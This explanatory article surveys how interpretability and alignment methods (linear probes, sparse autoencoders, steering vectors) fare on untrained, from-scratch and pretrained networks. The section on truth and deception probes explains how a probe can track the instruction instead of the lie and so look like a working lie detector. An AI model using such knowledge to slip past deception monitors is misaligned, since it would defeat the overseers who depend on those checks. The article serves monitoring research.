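# Which AI alignment techniques depend on pretraining

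## Starting points: untrained, trained from scratch and pretrained

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend and checking whether they do. Some alignment methods work on a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off this activity. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a few items from a large learned dictionary. A steering vector is added to the activity while the model runs, to change what the model does. Other methods train the model or help people supervise it. Preference learning fits a model to human comparisons between outputs, and reward training reinforces outputs that earn a high score. In debate, two models argue against each other before a less capable judge. Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable model with labels from a less capable one.

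Most published work on alignment techniques uses language models that have been pretrained, meaning they have already learned from a huge body of text. Pretraining is expensive, so researchers often want to try a technique on something smaller, such as a little network that plays one game or solves one puzzle. Whether they can learn anything about large language models from such a test depends on what pretraining contributes to the technique. The phrase "without pretraining" is ambiguous, because it can describe a network that is untrained or one that is trained from scratch.

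### One classifier, three starting points

Suppose a neural network sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It does this with a long chain of arithmetic. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the chain. Training changes them in small steps that bring the output closer to the right answer, and afterwards they stay fixed. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which differ from one review to the next. The pattern of activations that encodes a review is the network's *representation* of that review. A useful representation puts positive and negative reviews far enough apart for a simple rule to separate them.

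A network can learn such a representation without labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A cut-off on that unit's value was enough to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

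Developers now usually start from a model that somebody else has pretrained. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words missing from ordinary text. To turn it into a sentiment classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled reviews, a stage called *fine-tuning*. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that when fine-tuning the large version of BERT, only the 2,048 weights in the output layer start out random, out of roughly 340 million.

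One architecture therefore has three possible starting points. An *untrained* network has random weights and has learned nothing. A network *trained from scratch* also began with random weights, but has since trained on the task under study and on nothing else. A *pretrained* network learned from broad data before it met the task. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, compared several of these conditions on the smaller BERT, with these accuracies in percent:

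| Task | Pretrained, no fine-tuning | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a sentence from a film review positive?) | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply, contradict or leave open another?) | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer to a question?) | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |

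The 49.1% in the top row is about chance because BERT has no sentiment output until someone trains one, so it doesn't show that a pretrained model lacks information about sentiment. A linear probe is the fairer test. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports 89.1% on the same dataset for a classifier whose only input is the activations of a language model with half a billion weights.

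Now take the claim that sentiment classification "fails without pretraining". On an untrained network it does fail, trivially, since random weights produce guesses. Trained from scratch, the same network gets four sentences in five right. On QNLI, training from scratch gets nowhere, even with 130,000 examples. A researcher who compared pretrained BERT only with random weights would see failure on all four tasks and miss the difference between sentiment and QNLI entirely. (The from-scratch scores may be somewhat too low. Kovaleva and colleagues gave every network the three passes over the data that suit a pretrained BERT, and a network that starts from nothing may need more.)

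### Three strengths of dependence

"Needs pretraining" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that a method needs *some learned features*, so it works on any network that has learned something relevant, however narrow. A stronger claim is that it needs *broad pretraining*, so it would not work on a network trained only on the task. The strongest is that it needs *particular content* in the pretraining data, so it would fail on a model pretrained on just as much text about other things.

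Running a method on a network with random weights tests whether the method depends on anything the network has learned. If it gives the same result on an untrained network as on a trained one, it does not. If it fails on the untrained network, it needs some learned features, but this doesn't show that those features must come from pretraining.

Testing whether broad pretraining matters requires a comparison with a network that has learned from the task alone. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) made this comparison for image classifiers that must learn from partly wrong labels. An untrained network's representations showed no grouping by class, but groups appeared after pretraining on the task's own images without labels. Twenty passes of this narrow pretraining gave better results than starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. The benefit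 came from learned features and did not require broad pretraining.

Testing a method on successive checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during pretraining, shows how much pretraining the method needs before it starts to work. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), for instance, steering towards anger or fear became possible at earlier checkpoints than steering towards sadness. But grammar, word meanings and factual knowledge all improve together during pretraining, so these tests don't isolate what made the method start working.

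Isolating the cause requires changing the pretraining data, and sentiment classification has unusually good evidence of this kind. *Neural Semi-supervised Learning for Text Classification Under Large-Scale Pretraining* (2020) pretrained a model on text from the same domain as the task. With 50 labelled reviews, the model reached 93.8% accuracy on IMDb, about what RoBERTa, a successor of BERT pretrained on general text, achieved with 5,000. By contrast, Radford and colleagues pretrained their network on product reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Its accuracy rose by little more than one point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold, and they suspected this was because product reviews do not discuss hospitality and location.

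*Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021) made a harsher change by mapping each word token to a different one, so that whatever a pretrained model knew about a word was now attached to the wrong word. Pretrained models still beat models trained from scratch on six of eight language tasks, but they did worse on sentiment. This is roughly what one would expect if sentiment depends on knowing that "dreary" is bad, while other tasks benefit from something in pretraining that remains useful when word meanings are scrambled.

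Comparing scores can miss differences between networks, though, because two networks may fit the same training data by different rules. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained an image network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which the animal's colour correlated with its species. The network relied mostly on colour when it started from random weights, but mostly on species when it started from ImageNet weights, presumably because ImageNet contains many dogs and cats. A small network trained from scratch can therefore match a pretrained one on familiar examples but behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

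### Why pretraining makes later training cheap

For sentiment classification, pretraining mainly reduces the number of labelled examples needed to train a good classifier. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pretrained a modest language model on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on 100 labelled film reviews. It matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When the language model was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews before learning the task, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. With all the labelled reviews available, the advantage nearly disappeared, with 5.00% error for the pretrained model against 5.63% for the network trained from scratch.

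A simple theoretical model shows where such savings can come from. Imagine $d$ candidate features, of which only $s$ matter. Pretraining has already picked out most of them and missed $m$. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, for a very simple kind of network and data without noise, the number of examples needed grows as

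$$s + m\log d .$$

Searching through all $d$ candidates is the demanding part, and fine-tuning has to do it only for the $m$ missing features. With a million candidates, 100 relevant features and five missing, the expression is about 170. With all 100 missing, it is about 1,480. The guarantee assumes that pretraining selected no irrelevant features and got the sign of each relevant one it selected correct, which can't be ensured for any real model.

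In large networks nobody can count features this way, but one can measure how small a change to the weights will do. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze all $D$ weights of a pretrained model at their values $\theta_0^D$ and trained only a short list of $d$ numbers, $\theta^d$. A fixed random map $P$ spreads those numbers over the whole network:

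$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d).$$

The list starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest $d$ at which training reaches 90% of the score that ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

The often-quoted claim that "200 parameters are enough" comes from a measured figure of 207, for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, a dataset of some 3,700 sentence pairs in which the model must spot paraphrases. This is the best case; RoBERTa-Base needed 896 and BERT-Base 1,608. It also relies on a variant that learns how strongly to change each layer, and the plain method needed 322. The 90% bar is also lower than it sounds. The fine-tuned BERT of Kovaleva and colleagues scored 82.3% on MRPC, and 90% of that is 74%. Their scores imply that about 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" is right 68% of the time.

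A checkpoint sweep in the same work is better evidence. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from random weights and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks, two of them sentiment tasks, every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily on all six, though pretraining did not use the task data. For some tasks it could not be measured at the earliest checkpoints, because fine-tuning was unstable or did no better than always giving the most common answer. The architecture and tasks stayed the same, so it is hard to attribute the fall to anything but pretraining.

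They also tied the small number of parameters to generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. For a model trained in this restricted way with $d$ free parameters on $n$ examples, the true error exceeds the training error by at most a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which doesn't depend on the total size of the network. For 207 parameters and 3,700 examples, the square root is about 0.24. With hundreds of millions of free parameters, it would be far above 1 and the bound would be uninformative.

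Since then the number has shrunk further. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, on top of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 53.2% with 196 trained numbers, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training changes only its style, for example by making answers longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data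 included similar problems. If so, being able to train so few numbers depends partly on specific content in the pretraining data.

The share of weights that training needs depends on the network's size and the difficulty of the target as well as on pretraining, so a small intrinsic dimension alone is not proof of pretraining. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, found that a tiny pretrained BERT could learn SST-2 with 0.43–0.62% of its adjustable weights, against 14–32% for two small image networks trained from scratch. They warn that the comparison is uncontrolled because the tasks, models and success criteria differ. A larger image network, also trained from scratch, needed under 0.2%, but its target was easy because the fully trained reference classified only 36% of images correctly on the simpler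 of two datasets.

### Pretraining on random labels

Pretraining can help even when its labels are meaningless. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 small photographs with random labels, which it could only memorize because they carried no information about the pictures. They then trained the same network on 25,000 other photographs with their real labels, and it learned faster than a network that started from random weights.

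Maennel and colleagues found that the speed-up came from the network learning the statistical structure of its inputs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the first-layer weights come to vary along those same directions. For normally distributed inputs, they proved that the covariance matrix of the weights has the same eigenvectors as that of the data. Training also makes weights larger, which has the same effect as taking bigger steps later, but the speed-up remained after they shrank the weights back to their original size.

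They could skip the pretraining by computing suitable starting weights for a small network directly from the images, layer by layer. After 100 steps on the real task, the network classified 40% of test images correctly, compared with 31% when it started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 56% and 53%.

This pretraining can speed up later learning, but the effect is fragile. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, the same pretraining slowed later learning, because many units in the later layers stopped responding. In the paper's opening example, pretraining lowered the final test accuracy on real labels whether it sped up learning or slowed it. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) also found a speed-up in small networks learning parity and modular addition.

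Language models show something similar. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) took models pretrained on artificial tasks and replaced each group of weights with random values that had the same mean and spread. Starting from these random weights gave, on average, 39% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) improved a model's prediction of natural data without training it on any natural data.

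*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of preliminary training data, three artificial and one code. With the same total compute, none did better than training on natural language alone. The paper also found that gains in earlier work depended on how the experimenters had set the random initial weights. This matters when comparing a pretrained network with an untrained one, because they differ in the simple statistics of their weights as well as in what they have learned. A stricter control would give the untrained network random weights with the same mean and spread as the pretrained network's.

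## Probes and sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Even an untrained network's activations depend on its input. The words "nurse" and "surgeon" produce different patterns, so a method that reads activations can detect differences between inputs before the network has learned anything. Comparison with an untrained network is therefore especially important for probes and sparse autoencoders.

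### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher collects labelled statements, runs each one through the model without changing its weights, and records the activations at one layer, either at the last word or averaged over all the words. Each statement is now a list $x$ of perhaps two thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

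$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, to make $p$ high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then scores the probe on statements outside its training set. Two common scores are accuracy and AUROC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

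Researchers keep probes simple because a very flexible probe could succeed through its own capacity to learn. Lee and Kondor (2026) make this point in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* and also give a mathematical reason to prefer linear probes. If two models always produce the same output scores, under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A fair family of probes should therefore work equally well on either model's activations. Lee and Kondor prove that the only such families of limited size are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree-one case.

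Even a linear probe can memorize its training labels. With 2,000 adjustable weights, it can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 examples, including a random one. Testing on new sentences doesn't always expose memorization. If the label depends on a single word, and the same words appear in training and testing, the probe can memorize which label goes with each word.

Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task assigns each word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, the probe can only get them right by memorizing each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only five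 points.

Another control from the same period is the random encoder, a copy of the network with random weights. The researcher trains the same probe on this copy for the same task and compares its score with the score on the original network. This tests what pretraining contributes more directly than selectivity does, because selectivity only tests the probe's ability to memorize and can be high even if the network has learned nothing relevant.

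The chance level needs checking too, especially when a method picks the best of many candidates. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for single activation dimensions whose sign marks a concept. On random sets of 50 words, a dimension fixed in advance would score about 0.5, but the best dimension reached about 0.63 to 0.65 (the 95th percentile of 100 such sets) because it was chosen from thousands.

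### How much of a probe's accuracy needs no training

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for sparse autoencoders that includes an untrained baseline for ordinary probes. The comparison uses Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights whose developers also released its initial random weights. Probes were right 94% of the time on the trained model's activations and 84% of the time on activations from the model with random weights.

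If guessing gives 50%, the untrained network supplies

$$\frac{84-50}{94-50} \approx 77\%$$

of the above-chance accuracy. The benchmark consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography belongs to a member of a given profession, and its description guarantees only that at least a fifth of the examples are positive. If exactly a fifth were, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%, and the untrained share would drop to 4 points out of 14, or 29%.

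The more common answer is probably right less than 80% of the time on these tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the same framework and put random guessing at 50%. Its weakest probes averaged 61%, less than a probe would score by always giving the more common answer if that answer were right 80% of the time. If chance is between 50% and 61%, the highest plausible level, roughly 70–77% of the above-chance accuracy on these tasks requires no training of the network.

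This is less surprising given the tasks, which are to identify a document's language, a file's programming language, or whether a news article is about sport. The words are mostly enough to do this, and an untrained network's activations still carry information about them. The trained model still made far fewer mistakes (6% against 16%), which comparing above-chance accuracy tends to hide.

An untrained network's score can also understate how much the words alone reveal. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for morally loaded language, using 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy, averaged over layers, rose from 58.6% at step 0 to 94.2% by step 4,000. A classifier that only counts words, without a neural network, scored 86%. The untrained activations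 presumably contained the same word information, but in a form this probe could not learn to use from a few hundred sentences. Most of the rise therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about morality beyond which words are loaded.

A harder dataset separates the two by using pairs that keep the action and change a milder word, as in lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of sentence construction and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no key words with them. Transfer accuracy was 55% at step 0, about chance, and had levelled off near 82% by step 9,000. At the end of pretraining it was 84.8%, against 59.8% for the word-counting classifier. Here the untrained and word-counting baselines are close, and the gain over both is good evidence that the network learned something.

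Accuracy barely moved between step 4,000 and step 36,000 on the simpler dataset, so it is not much help for comparing later checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise the activations could take before the probe failed. In raw units this tolerance changed a lot over training, but most of the change came from the size of the activations. Corrected for size, the tolerance rose only from 13.8 to 15.0.

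### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The method rests on a hypothesis called *superposition*: a network represents more features than it has activation dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few of them at a time. The SAE tries to recover those directions. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a long list of strengths $z$, and a decoder uses these to rebuild the activations:

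$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes using many items at once. Each column of $W_D$ is one item in the dictionary. Other versions drop the second penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

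A dictionary may have tens of thousands of items, so researchers use language models to interpret them automatically. A model reads passages in which an item is strongly active and writes a description, such as "words about economic development". A language model then uses the description to predict where the item is active in other text. The item's automatic interpretability score measures how good those predictions are.

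Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained separate SAEs on the normal model and on four altered versions:

- the model at step 0, with its original random weights;
- a model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace each trained weight matrix;
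- the same, except that the model keeps its trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and the matching matrix at the output;
- a control with trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears.

A token is a word or part of a word. The control removes any consistent link between text and activations, so its items should be impossible to describe.

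For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 items at random and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The same model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marked tokens had activated the item. On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar between trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the dictionary size.

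The scores are similar because an item that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and its activity is easy to predict. At layer 12 of the untrained 6.9B model, one item responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis clubs, patient simulators or running shoes. Another, at layer 4, responded to "papers". In the trained model, an item at layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, and its description covered growth, progress and business.

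To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages in which an item is most active and computed the share $p_t$ of its activity that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

is zero if the item responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more general concepts. In the randomized models it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. The control had high entropy throughout, but its descriptions failed. Only the trained models had many items that responded to a wide variety of tokens and still matched their descriptions. Entropy alone is thus not a measure of abstraction, since pure noise has plenty of it, but together with the interpretability score it does tell the networks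 apart.

An SAE may find interpretable features in a random network because the network preserves sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features from a large set, $x = Dz$, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

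Their version with trained embeddings keeps some of what the network learned in pretraining. Nalagatla and colleagues found that they could detect nearly all of 175 concepts, including animals, emotions and professions, from trained models' embeddings alone. An item that groups related words could therefore come from pretraining even if every later layer is random. But the fully randomized versions scored about as well, so trained embeddings can't be the main reason for the similar scores.

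### Where trained networks do better

Trained and random networks score similarly on measures that average how describable the items are, but they differ on tests of whether the items correspond to particular concepts. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 items on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with trained weights and once with random weights. The SAEs on the trained model were much better at picking out labelled concepts with a few items and at removing an unwanted association (for example, making a classifier of professions stop relying on gender). On the random model, the SAE items did about as well as individual activation dimensions, or worse. Automatic interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, consistent with what Heap and colleagues found using a somewhat different scoring method.

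The random network did better on one score, targeted probe perturbation. To compute it, researchers train a probe for each of several classes, delete the items most relevant to one class, and check whether that class's probe gets worse while the others stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the score only measures changes. The random network may also have done better because items tied to single words are unlikely to serve two classes at once, but nobody has tested that explanation. The metric was designed to compare SAEs on one model, so it can be misleading when the models differ.

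SAEs distinguish trained networks from random ones more clearly in chess than in language. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2024 study by Karvonen, Wright and others found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with language to the data. A rare word such as "serendipitous" already stands for a concept and appears in few places, so a dictionary of single words looks meaningful. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, has no word of its own in the record of moves, so a network has to compute it from the moves so far.

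SAEs need learned features of some kind in this case, but these don't require broad pretraining, because a network can learn chess from chess games alone. Small networks trained on games may also be a better place to test SAEs than one might guess from the language results, since trained and untrained networks are easier to tell apart there.

### Randomizing the dictionary instead of the model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that random baselines do well, but Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and left the language models fully trained. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature activates, at random values. In the third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine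 similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

These are their results for one type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, all starting from uniformly random directions:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction (explained variance) | Probing with the best single item | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
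| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing a few dictionary items can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still completes a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". The soft-frozen dictionary performed as well as the trained one on this test, and its automatic interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one.

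The paper says the baselines match trained SAEs, which slightly overstates their performance. Its main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single frozen dictionary in the table matches the trained SAEs on all three. Across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The gaps are still small, given that the baseline dictionaries are partly random.

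The soft-frozen dictionary still has room for a good deal of learning, so the two fully frozen baselines are the stricter test. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of lining up closely with an arbitrary feature, because 73,728 random directions cover almost none of a space with 2,304 dimensions. But a vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

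A synthetic experiment supports the paper's main point without relying on frozen parts. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Each of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance in the data, so they reconstructed it well, but they missed most of the features. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

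Comparing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a random dictionary tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. Gemma is still pretrained in this comparison, so high scores for frozen dictionaries can still come from structure that pretraining created in its activations.

### Probes for truth and deception

Safety researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model's output conflicts with what it internally represents as true. An untrained baseline matters because a probe that only picks up words or instructions would be no use against a model that lies in unfamiliar circumstances.

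Truth probes have been tested against a random-weight baseline, and they did much better on the pretrained network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about which class an animal belongs to. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, while all four probes reached 1.0 with the pretrained weights. The baseline is probably near chance here, compared with 84% in SAEBench, because true and false statements of this sort use largely the same words, so a network that only passes words along gives a probe little to tell them apart. The test covers only one dataset and one layer.

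Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction comes from pretraining. Their comparison shows that it depends on learned weights, but they did not test a network trained from scratch on a narrow set of facts.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained one-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) from random weights on artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, like "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes were correct in 99% of sequences and random in the other 1%. The network learned the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly tell true sequences from false ones.

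Tracking truth lowers the network's loss because a wrong first attribute means the second will be random too. With many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is true reduces the loss on the second attribute by the binary entropy of the share of true sequences. This reduction is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are, which was still enough for the network to learn to track truth.

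Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the signal arises. The network adds the attribute it memorized for the subject to its activations and subtracts the attribute actually present. In a true sequence the two largely cancel, so the activation vector is shorter than in a false one. The network then rescales its activations to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. Before the rescaling, the probe did no better than always giving the more common answer.

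Small transformers trained from scratch on English sentences, with one kind of fact at a time, went through the same two phases. So a truth direction doesn't require broad pretraining, but it does seem to require particular content, since networks that saw only true sequences in the main experiments never developed one. Natural text may contain what is needed. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. They present their mechanism as one possible way a truth direction could form and do not claim that large language models use it.

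Breadth of training may matter more for how far a truth probe generalizes. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics on Llama-2-7B, worked on four on Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six on the 70-billion-weight instruction-tuned model. These models differ in both size and training data, so the trend can't be attributed to either. Still, a small network trained on one kind of fact could have a much less useful truth direction than a large model.

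Later training on instructions and preferences seems to add little to the direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes had very similar accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B before and after such training, and that probes transferred between the versions with little loss. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo model, the probe's direction after pretraining had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with its direction after later training, and the directions from the later stages were almost identical to one another. These comparisons start from a fully pretrained model, so they can't show when during pretraining the direction appeared.

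Baselines from untrained networks or early checkpoints are hard to find in 2025 and 2026 work on deception probes. The omission matters because an untrained network might do well on a probe's training task without representing deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a typical recipe, using Gemma 2 9B. Researchers instruct the model to act as an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same beginning of a statement about blue whales in both cases. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart from the activations. The instructions contain different words, and even random attention layers mix information from earlier words into later positions, so a probe might separate the cases in an untrained network too.

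A probe that detects only the instruction can look like a good lie detector. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, its verdict agrees with whether the model actually lied at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

where $d$ is the rate of lying under each instruction. With lies in 5% of honest cases and 90% of deceptive ones, that is 92.5%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses this kind of confusion and uses the term "perfect aliasing" for the case where the rate reaches 100%. It recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts, and applying one fixed direction across conditions before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

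*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* guards against the simplest version of the problem by testing on ten datasets in which the model writes responses to varied scenarios. A randomized copy of Gemma could not write those responses, but it could process the ones the trained model wrote. A probe's score on that copy would show how much a probe can get from the text alone.

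## Activation steering in a maze agent and in language models

Steering changes a network's activations while the network runs, whereas a probe only reads them. Steering succeeds only if the network's behaviour changes in the intended way. An untrained network's outputs are close to random, so it has no organized behaviour to redirect. Steering therefore needs some learned features. A small agent trained only to play a maze game can help show whether those features must come from broad pretraining.

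### Building and adding a steering vector

A researcher starts with two sets of inputs that differ in one property, such as rude and polite replies to the same questions. The network processes both sets, and the researcher averages the activations of each set at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$ that a new input produces at that layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

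$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The weights stay as they were. A positive $\alpha$ should make replies ruder and a negative one more polite.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two rude replies produce $(4,1)$ and $(6,3)$, with mean $(5,2)$, and two polite replies produce $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$, with mean $(2,3)$. The steering vector $v$ is the rude mean minus the polite mean, $(3,-1)$. If a new input produces $(2,2)$, adding $v$ at full strength gives $(5,1)$, and adding half of it gives $(3.5,1.5)$. Within each pair, the two replies also differ by $(2,2)$. This difference might reflect the topic of the question, and it cancels out of $v$ because both sets cover the same topics.

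### A maze agent trained from scratch

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and sees each maze as a small colour image. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues call the network "pretrained", but only in the sense that it had already been trained. It was trained from scratch, on mazes alone.

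During training the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a junction, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice depends partly on the layout. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which affected the choice even after the model accounted for the number of steps along the path.

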